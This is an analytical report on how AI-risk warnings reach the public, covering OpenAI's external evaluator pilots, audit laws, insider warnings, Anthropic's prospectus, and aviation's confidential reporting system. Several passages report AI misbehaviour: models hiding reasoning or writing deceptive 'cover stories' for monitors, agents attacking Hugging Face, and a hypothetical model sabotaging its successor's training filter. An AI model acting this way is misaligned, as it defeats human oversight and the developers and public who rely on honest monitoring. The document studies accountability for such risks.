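| Goodfire | What can a model's internal workings reveal about problems during training? | Internal models and systems | – | Some findings as the work progresses |

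METR has the most freedom to follow its own leads. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. According to Mowshowitz, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI and METR still had to agree on what a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, would cover.

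Transluce checks the tests behind OpenAI's claims. If OpenAI has no good test for manipulation, for example, readers learn little from a low manipulation rate in a system card. In the planned follow-up, Transluce would also see how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model. But the restriction on models used only inside OpenAI is serious. If these terms had applied to GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled, Transluce could have studied the model but could not have told the public anything about its results.

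Goodfire's work has the least to do with informing the public. Its researchers work on interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the results. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but that doesn't make Goodfire a fourth independent source of warnings.

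OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) set out the company's general approach to paying evaluators a year earlier. According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates them with money or subsidised computing power and never ties payment to favourable results. That rules out the crudest kind of pressure. Judging any subtler pressure would require knowing how much each of the four receives and what share of its income that is.

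### Apollo's terms for redactions and conversations

Apollo's terms with OpenAI cover what happens when the two disagree. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Conversations with staff fall under a stricter rule. Apollo can publish something an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement (the agreement calls this "attestation") or if Apollo can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

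Apollo calls its right to describe such limits "meta-transparency". This clearly improves on the summer's monitoring review, in which evaluators had to keep quiet about redactions. Readers who can see that a company has withheld something can at least be sceptical, as buyers are of silent sellers in Grossman and Milgrom's argument.

How sceptical readers should be depends on how often the company refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose half of the statements Apollo submits are damaging, and OpenAI declines to confirm 80% of those. If it declines only 20% of the harmless ones, a statement it declines to confirm has an 80% chance of being damaging. If it guards its secrets so closely that it also declines 60% of the harmless ones, the chance falls to 57%, barely above the 50% readers would assume without a refusal.

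### One unfavourable finding, from discovery to publication

Suppose employees at OpenAI use a new model for coding, and in 14 of 900 sessions it tries to weaken the filter that checks its successor's training data. Apollo is testing four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and even one clear case would refute that claim.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI restricts its access to certain models, periods and questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Apollo would therefore miss evidence of a problem in a model the agreement doesn't cover, or in sessions that took place after the agreed period. OpenAI can also withhold material because sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. Apollo can report that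 its access was limited, but it cannot describe evidence that it doesn't know exists.

Partial access may not be enough either. If OpenAI gives Apollo 50 of the 900 sessions, chosen at random, there is about a 45% chance that they include none of the 14. Apollo could then truthfully report that it found no subversion, but readers would need to know that it looked at only 50 sessions.

An engineer who saw the attempts might tell Apollo about them. If OpenAI hasn't approved her as a contact, the evaluators must involve the company before they have a substantive conversation with her, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report. OpenAI would then learn who had raised the concern. Given the October dismissals and the lack of protection under SB 53 for talking to evaluators, she might well say nothing, and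 Apollo's report would not show that her account was missing.

If she is an approved contact, she can describe the attempts freely, but Apollo still has to ask OpenAI to confirm them or find its own evidence. If OpenAI refuses and Apollo can't get the logs, Apollo could publish only that the company had declined to confirm a statement. A careful reader would notice this but couldn't tell whether the statement concerned 14 attempts to corrupt a future model or something minor, such as a scheduling problem.

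Now suppose Apollo gets the logs and counts the 14 sessions itself. It no longer needs OpenAI's confirmation, and OpenAI can't demand that Apollo drop the conclusion because it is embarrassing. But OpenAI could still argue that the number of sessions, the model's identity and the filter's design are confidential. Apollo might then have to dilute its warning from "the model tried to weaken its successor's training filter in 14 of 900 sessions" to "we observed some attempts at subversion", with a note that OpenAI had removed supporting evidence.

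The finding would also arrive late, because it belongs in Apollo's second report, which covers evaluations, internal deployment and detectability and follows a first report on training. OpenAI's protocols provide for responsible disclosure periods, which normally means delays that let a company fix a flaw before others hear of it. Until then, regulators and other developers might not even learn that a model had tried something.

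OpenAI itself would presumably hear about the 14 sessions within days, which may be the arrangement's greatest practical benefit. An outsider who had no stake in the release schedule and reported to someone senior might have got the May and June warnings through.

### Access that falls short of an employee's

As soon as OpenAI announced the agreements, critics compared them with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could use OpenAI's internal Slack. She asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

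Without Slack access, an evaluator can use logs and saved models to help establish what a model did, but she can't read the staff messages she needs to find out what the company knew about a problem and whether anyone acted on it. A full Slack archive would also contain personal, legal and commercial matters unrelated to her work, but OpenAI could limit her access to the channels about safety and incidents. Korbak had talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack during the Hugging Face investigation, so some such arrangement was possible.

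Mowshowitz considers the four evaluators good choices and is glad the work is happening. His main complaint is that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a large gap. For example, OpenAI has promised not to let its ability to monitor models fall below a limit it hasn't made public. An evaluator could confidentially check whether OpenAI has set that limit and kept to it.

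The three researchers OpenAI dismissed also regard the agreements as a retreat. Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni says that in his last week he heard evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access, asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and got no good answer. Both have reason to be angry with OpenAI, but anyone can check that the published terms differ from the promise.

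OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that evaluators could ask to speak to employees who weren't yet approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo can suggest staff contacts, but OpenAI chooses them.

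Starting small is reasonable when an outsider could take valuable secrets to a competitor, a risk that worries AI companies, according to Reuters. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI promised one level of access and delivered another. If Altman had offered short pilots with limited access in September, far fewer people would have objected in November.

By December the pilot may have become narrower still. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The article doesn't identify where he said this and includes no response from OpenAI, so it is weak evidence. If the quotation is accurate, Apollo may be unable to reach a conclusion on several of its four claims. The public would at least know why, because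 Apollo had negotiated the right to describe limits.

### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic had the idea first, but TecnoAndroid wrote in November that OpenAI seemed to be the first to act on it. Anthropic's most concrete step was its October rule that staff should share information with METR by default.

That rule reverses the default in OpenAI's agreements. An Anthropic engineer who is worried about a training run can raise it with METR without waiting for her employer to select her as a contact, whereas Apollo depends on OpenAI to approve both the people and the material. Anthropic's default should therefore reveal more problems that an evaluator wouldn't think to ask about, at least outside the subject of architectures, which is excluded.

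OpenAI's agreements have the advantage of specifying the questions, and Apollo's terms also state what Apollo may publish if it and OpenAI disagree. A rule that gives an evaluator generous access to information inside a company doesn't establish how much of that information the evaluator may later share.

### Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the evaluator

OpenAI chose the four organisations. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves individual team members and decides which employees they may interview. A company should be able to exclude someone with a conflict of interest or a record of leaking. But the same power would let it exclude the researcher most likely to ask an awkward question, and outsiders could hardly tell which reason applied.

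The pilots are short, so OpenAI can stop working with an evaluator it dislikes by not arranging another. Transluce's agreement lasts six weeks, and its access to information about release decisions depends on the follow-up in 2027. METR was still negotiating its monitoring assessment. Each organisation will write its report knowing that the company it describes decides whether it can return. Even an honest researcher who is unsure whether to write "serious" or "notable" may therefore choose the milder word.

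Evaluators have reasons to resist influence from the companies. Their value depends on their reputation, and an evaluator that missed an obvious danger would find it hard to persuade anyone again. According to The Information, Goodfire turned down an offer to become part of OpenAI, which had considered paying more than $5 billion for it. That shows some independence, but it also shows how much a company might be willing to pay for the firm that inspects its models.

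OpenAI's protocols require disclosure of conflicts of interest, set cooling-off periods, and include a process for resolving disputes. Cooling-off periods usually restrict how soon people can move between an evaluator and the company it evaluates. These rules are sensible, but OpenAI wrote them, with the evaluators' input. A stronger arrangement would have a third party, such as a fund that all developers must contribute to, pay the evaluators and decide whether they return.

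### Audits in law and in the White House Accord

OpenAI also presents the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on September 29. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing its commitment as independent assessments of its safety controls. Mondaq summarises two laws on auditing that California passed in the same month.

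| Measure | Does a developer have to have an audit? | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signatories promised one, but nobody can enforce the promise in court | Whatever the company and its auditor agree to release |
| California's AB 1405 | No, but anyone who audits compliance with state AI law must register from January 1, 2029 | A register of auditors |
| California's SB 813 | No, but auditors can apply for a state credential | Auditors' yearly reports on their methods and funding go to the Legislature and a state agency |

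AB 1405 sets stricter independence rules than any of the November agreements. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. The auditor must report whether the company followed its internal safety standards, the question Mowshowitz found missing from all four pilots.

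These rules probably won't apply to the pilots, because AB 1405 covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If they did, Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI might be a problem. Apollo worked with the company on testing its training against scheming, and Apollo's pilot builds on that work. Stress-testing a method differs from designing it, but an auditor that has already judged a method sound may be slow to change its mind.

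SB 813 gives companies a reason to commission an audit voluntarily. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the fact that the developer had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. But a company can order an audit when it expects a good result and skip it when it expects a bad one, and no law will draw attention to the omission. California could remove that choice by requiring an audit.

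According to Random Lengths News, a California newspaper, Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of September 18 asked experts to consider proposals that included requiring frontier developers to host a state-designated verifier in their labs and to have their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments checked. The recommendations California issued in November cannot impose these requirements without the Legislature.

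Congress may also act before the states do. The FRONTIER Act would bring Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, under federal control, and Anthropic's draft bill would override state rules on outside audits. The draft's 72-hour rule for imminent dangers would let a registered evaluator warn officials without the developer's permission, even if the public still had to wait for the redacted report.

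## Resignations, open letters and anonymous warnings to the press

An employee who can't get a warning past her managers or into an evaluator's report can still take it to the public. She can talk to a journalist anonymously, sign an open letter, speak on camera, or resign and explain why. The company can't redact what she says, but the public has to judge her warning without the logs and test results, and mostly hears it second-hand.

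### What more than two dozen sources told Axios

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a deceptive "cover story" for the humans monitoring them.

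Some sources thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

Readers could check part of this. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly have unreleased models that are more capable than their products. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI had also published evidence that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

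Outsiders can't check the most alarming claims, because the article doesn't identify the models, describe the tests or give a failure rate. The "cover story" claim especially needs numbers and transcripts. Astra was harder to monitor in ordinary tests mainly because it wrote less, which requires no intent to deceive. The newer models may be doing something worse, but readers can't tell from the article.

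"Many employees" is also vague. If the two companies had 5,000 employees between them and only 5% thought the models unsafe to release, that would be 250 people, easily enough to supply two dozen sources, some of whom worked at neither company. The number of sources makes it unlikely that Mills was relaying one person's grievance, but it doesn't show how common the worry is. Colleagues who discuss the same incidents also aren't independent witnesses.

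OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson, as quoted by Mills, disputed that employees are worried. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the article has no response from executives to the fear that they would put profits first.

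Anthropic is right that harm can occur before a release, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. Some of Mills's sources want the companies to keep their best models in-house and sell only limited access through products. Developers publish system cards when they launch models, so keeping models in-house could make the public more dependent on anonymous employees to learn what those models can do.

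### From "many employees" to "nearly universal"

The claim grew stronger within a day, starting at Axios. Mills wrote that many employees doubted the models could be released safely, but the headline on her article called them "too powerful to ever release".

Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, wrote that staff were starting to suspect their leaders were too focused on winning the AI race to care. Mills's sources had made a different criticism, that executives were out of touch. Wright also reported that some insiders believed the models had crossed "a critical threshold". According to Mills, internal models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, but Wright may have meant a different threshold.

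Some headlines exaggerated the insiders' warnings. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026) added secrecy and terror. Business Today's *Stop training new models* took its title from the position of some insiders, although the article explained that others disagreed. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* retold the story briefly without exaggerating, and kept the disagreement, the anonymous sourcing and both companies' replies.

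Politicians then used the report to support their own proposals. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collects their statements. Senator Brian Schatz called the risks "imminent" and the alarm "nearly universal", which Mills's sources had not claimed. Senator Mark Kelly asked for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies. Senator Chris Van Hollen said big tech was refusing to stop. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development immediately, which only some of the insiders supported. He later told the Senate that many of the world's most knowledgeable people say "we cannot control" the technology, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

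Representative Greg Casar probably gave the most useful response when he said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. At a hearing, legislators could ask which model failed which test. Witnesses who lied would risk prosecution, and the pending federal whistleblower bill would protect employees who report to members of Congress.

Other readers dismissed the report. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), a partisan repost, relays most of the claims fairly accurately, but it introduces the report as "AI FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt), which gives its readers a reason to ignore them.

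### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On September 8 he resigned and wrote on X, under his own name, that both companies were "gambling with our lives". In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

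Coxon's claim was about what his colleagues believe, so a colleague could confirm it. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly called Coxon correct and added that the company had no plan yet. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes Hubinger's estimate, a chance of more than 10% "within the next decade". That period runs to about 2036, so Hubinger confirmed the fear but not quite Coxon's deadline of around 2030.

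Coxon narrowed his warning in later interviews. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. His post had accused both companies of irresponsibility. The statements are compatible if he considers the race itself irresponsible, but anyone who read only the post might have assumed he had seen a violation.

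He left after four months, two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said. Suppose that half of the people who issue dramatic warnings are sincere, and that 20% of the sincere ones would give up their shares, compared with 1% of the others. Someone who gives them up is then about 95% likely to be sincere, though they could still be wrong about the risk.

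Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". Legislators had a reason to worry, but they had little to investigate because Coxon had revealed no new incident or test result.

### Letters and recorded testimony

Employees can share the risk of speaking out by doing it together, as in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence policy. A company can hardly fire everyone who signs an appeal as popular as July's petition at OpenAI, but hundreds of people have to agree on the text. A letter can show that a demand has support, but it is a poor way to describe an alarming training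 run that few signatories have seen.

Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff objections have achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved, partly because companies fear that employees will decide they work for the bad guys and leave. If so, a letter can influence a company even if no politician reads it.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI systems' capabilities and motives, published individual video interviews on frominside.ai with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called ridiculously high.

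Smartmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* relays Palisade's own account of how it found the people it interviewed. Palisade approached people through its contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. It had recorded 22 interviews, ten of them still unpublished. The videos show that serious people at these companies hold such views, but not how many.

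### The warning in Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic gave its most formal warning to investors, in the prospectus where a company selling shares to the American public must describe the risks to its business. Journalists obtained a draft in September, and 80 of its 261 pages dealt with risk, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). In the public version, 93 of 335 pages, or 28%, dealt with risk. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had devoted about 14% of its prospectus to risk.

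According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them or let them operate with great autonomy. The Los Angeles Times dropped these conditions from its opening sentence and wrote that Anthropic's technology "poses" such risks.

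Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes a less famous but more informative sentence from the draft, in which Anthropic admits that models' awareness of its tests creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Apollo reached much the same conclusion about Astra. This gives investors and regulators reason to be cautious about good test results.

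Long lists of risks are common in IPO filings, Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The lists also protect the company, because the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a materially false or misleading registration document, generally without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Investors rarely lose money because a company overstated a danger, so the law mainly discourages companies from understating dangers.

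A true warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a lawsuit against Facebook over its warning that others might misuse its users' data, when Cambridge Analytica already had. Anthropic warned that its models could gain access to outsiders' systems after they had already done so at three organisations. Investors needed to know about those cases as well as the general risk.

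The table compares the prospectus with the other warnings.

| Warning | How specific it is | Is the speaker named? | What speaking cost | Liability if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios' sources | Types of failure, but no models, tests or rates | No | Possible dismissal if identified | Little in practice while anonymous; Axios could face a defamation suit |
| Coxon | Colleagues' beliefs and forecasts, no new incident | Yes | His job and unvested shares | Defamation for false facts, but rarely for opinions or forecasts |
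| Employee letters | A shared demand | Varies; some signatories of "Right to Warn" withheld their names | Probably less when hundreds sign | As for Coxon |
| frominside.ai | Personal estimates of the risk | Yes | Possible friction with an employer | As for Coxon |
| Anthropic's prospectus | General risks, some concrete limits on testing | The company and the officers who sign | Possible loss of investors | Investors can sue; deliberate falsehood can be a crime |

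SB 53 bans only developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to Axios could carry more legal risk than the accusations they answered. This risk gives readers some reason to trust a company's denial when it is precise, but it also gives companies a reason to be vague.

### Why people discount warnings

Suspicion of marketing is reasonable, because a product described as powerful enough to end the world sounds worth buying. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should absolutely distrust what she says because her employer pays her. But some of the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Hugging Face had no reason to advertise OpenAI's agents when it reported the attack. Admitting that it has no plan for controlling its future products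 would also be an odd way for a company to advertise, although the admission could still make those products sound impressive.

Rivalry gives companies another motive, because a leading developer can gain from rules that slow its competitors. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits for the whole industry two days before the Axios report. Anthropic's draft federal bill strengthened suspicion of self-interest. Wiblin complains that under it, an order to halt a model would expire after 45 days and the government would have to prove its case again to renew it. But the employees who want to end all new training are asking for a rule that would stop their own companies' work, which a company seeking an advantage would be unlikely to request. Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could stop on their own.

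People who dismiss warnings can have interests too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI models, called the fears a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. He also said that "we have to shut the labs down" if the models prove unsafe.

Some listeners suspect ideology, since safety researchers often know each other and may have absorbed the same beliefs before they saw any evidence. Palisade's method of finding speakers does little to dispel this suspicion. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers well beyond one social circle about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Among the 1,489 who answered, the median was 10% and the mean 18%. Only about a tenth of those contacted replied, and worried people may have been more willing to respond, but the survey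 is still much better evidence of what the field thinks than a dozen interviews.

Experts disagree about the risk, and in the same survey the mean estimate is well above the median because some respondents gave very high numbers. This disagreement is a good reason to reject anyone's precise estimate, but a poor reason to treat the risk as zero. A listener who rejects Irving's coin-toss estimate and accepts only the median still accepts a 10% chance of catastrophe.

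Many people find warnings about AI hardest to believe when they come from those who are still building it. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must reach superintelligence first. Both beliefs are convenient for people with well-paid jobs, which is a good reason to doubt them. It is a weaker reason to doubt the warning, because someone who wants to keep such a job with a clear conscience has more to gain from deciding that the danger is small. Coxon and Kokotajlo, who both left, also describe the danger as grave.

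### What the public believes

In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". The Hugging Face attack had been public for weeks by then, but the figure doesn't show how many respondents had heard of it, or whether it had changed their minds. Similarly, the 115 million views of Coxon's post don't show how many people read and believed it.

In August 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and found that 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Among 1,013 AI experts whom Pew surveyed separately, the figures were 55% and 53%. Even before the break-ins, many people would therefore have distrusted a warning from a company or a regulator.

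Three experiments published in 2025 also bear on Huang's charge of distraction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI. Headlines about existential danger made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. A headline in a survey is much weaker than months of alarming news, so the 2026 warnings may have had a different effect. To measure it, pollsters would have to ask the same people before and after a warning what they had heard and whom they believed.

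### The International AI Safety Report

Governments need a way to weigh such claims that doesn't depend on whose post spreads furthest. The main attempt to provide one is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. The report summarises existing research and doesn't recommend policies.

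They handle disagreement by describing it. The first edition records that experts broadly agreed that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, but disagreed widely about the next several years. Some considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so great. A minister who read this would not think the alarm "nearly universal" or dismiss it as the worry of a few eccentrics, but she would still have to decide which experts to believe.

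This care takes time. The writers finished the first edition on December 5, 2024, and it was published 55 days later. In the meantime, OpenAI announced much stronger results from a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about them. The second edition appeared in February 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents left their first message for each other. On a yearly schedule, the next edition would appear about seven months after the attack on Hugging Face.

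Bengio's team began publishing shorter updates between editions in October 2025 because the field was moving too fast for an annual report. These updates can cover public evidence sooner, but they can't include evidence that companies keep private. The scientists would need test results or transcripts to assess what Axios' sources described, and those were still inside OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026.

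## Aviation's confidential reporting system as a model

The employees who told Axios about unreleased models stayed anonymous, so readers could not ask them which model had failed which test. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report dangers confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), whose staff know who they are and can phone them with questions, but keep their names from their employers, the regulator and the public. After a crash, a separate investigator can demand evidence and publishes its findings. When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, he wanted AI developers to learn from aviation, but AI lacks several of the conditions that make the ASRS work.

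### The near miss before TWA 514

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

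AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, gives a more complicated account. United said it had also told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that the wording of clearances confused some of its crews. Linda Connell, who later directed the ASRS, recalled that the FAA said it "didn't know what to do with the information". If United told the FAA before the crash, part of the warning reached the right agency but didn't prevent the crash.

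The FAA started its own reporting programme in 1975. On an early form, the FAA promised not to discipline anyone who reported an incident within five days, except in cases such as crimes, accidents and reckless flying. According to AOPA, nobody sent in a report for six months. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, told the FAA that it could not be the one receiving the reports. The FAA then turned to NASA, which did aviation research and had no power over pilots' licences. NASA's system received about 400 reports a month in its early days.

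The union now supported the system, which may explain part of the increase. Still, pilots seem to have put little trust in a promise of leniency from the agency that could ground them.

### What happens to a report

A pilot fills in a form online or on paper. The top part, the ID strip, contains her name and contact details, and the rest describes what happened. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts with long experience in aviation read the report within five working days and may phone her to clarify it. They remove her name, her airline and anything else that could identify her. NASA then posts the strip back to her as proof that she reported, keeps no copy, and eventually destroys the original report, so it can no longer identify her to anyone who asks.

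The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two legal protections. The FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence if she broke the rule inadvertently, reported it within 10 days of when she knew or should have known about it, and has no other violation on record from the previous five years.

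Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of either to the FAA with the names still attached, and also sends crime reports to the Justice Department and accident reports to the accident investigator. The FAA can also penalise a pilot whose violation shows that she isn't competent to fly.

NASA (2017) stresses that the ASRS is not a system for whistleblowing or for holding people accountable. A whistleblower often wants the authorities to act against somebody, whereas a pilot may be reporting her own mistake. The closest equivalent to that pilot in AI might be the OpenAI staff on duty on June 27, who decided that the hacking evaluation did not need to stop. They know better than anyone why the alert looked harmless, and staff at other companies would benefit from hearing their explanation. But they have little reason to describe a mistake that could get them fired.

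### One report about a false taxiway

A pilot reported that a concrete area beside runway 25L at Los Angeles International Airport looked like a taxiway but led nowhere. A crew could mistake it for an exit and accidentally leave the runway. Koteskey traces this report, number 1951947, in *ASRS Reporting*.

NASA has two kinds of written alert, a bulletin for urgent hazards and a "For Your Information" notice for less urgent ones. It addressed a notice to the airport manager on January 19, 2023. The airport replied that the concrete was part of a road tunnel and had to stay. The concrete was already painted green with a yellow X and met the standards, but the airport accepted that the markings might be hard to see in bad weather and promised to enlarge the X and move it closer to the runway. NASA later published the exchange, which identifies the airport and the runway but not the pilot.

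NASA could not have ordered the airport to do any of this. It can only pass information to someone with the authority to act, but sometimes that is enough to start a larger inquiry. Hooey's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (2021) describes a case in which a pilot reported that the wings of an aircraft with added wingtips had oscillated in light turbulence, and the FAA then found about 40 similar incidents and began a formal safety review.

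### What 2.3 million reports cannot count

By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the system's database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Much of the experts' work is therefore reading reports that need no urgent response.

NASA credits the reports with contributing to several improvements, including collision-warning equipment and a 1981 rule that restricts cockpit crews to essential tasks at critical moments of a flight. NASA is judging its own programme, though, and it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. Flying also became safer for other reasons, such as better engines. The best evidence is probably individual cases like the one in Los Angeles, where the hazard, the alert and the response are all on record.

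The reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper arguing for confidential reporting, warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, although people sometimes treat them as one. Air traffic controllers used to submit about 1% of reports. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, that rose to about 10% after a new reporting programme for controllers began. The increase was presumably due to the programme rather than to controllers making more mistakes.

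Adverse events in medicine are also under-reported. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration Adverse* estimates that between 0.01% and 44% of adverse events from cholesterol drugs called statins reach the US regulator's database, depending on the type of event. One hundred reports could therefore represent anywhere from about 230 cases to a million.

If an AI reporting system received twice as many accounts of agents leaving their test environments, the agents might be escaping more often, or companies might have installed better monitors. To find out which, somebody would have to check a random sample of test runs. Charles Billings, who helped design the ASRS, thought its value came from studying the reports carefully, not from counting them.

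### Why aviation also has an investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigates crashes. It cannot fine anyone or write rules, but it can subpoena witnesses and records and examine the wreckage. It lets the airline and the manufacturer help collect the facts, since they know the aircraft best, but excludes their lawyers and writes the analysis itself. It publishes its findings and recommendations, and names the companies. By law, nobody can use the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to dispute the wording.

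Incident reporting and accident investigation make up for each other's weaknesses. A crew may not survive a crash, and NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* points out that survivors have strong reasons not to admit an error. Near misses are far more common than crashes, and the people involved can describe them. But the ASRS has to rely on pilots' own accounts, and it gets no reports from those who stay silent. The NTSB can check an account against the flight recorders and question people who would prefer not to talk. Its investigation of the TWA crash revealed United's near miss, and that discovery led to the creation of the ASRS.

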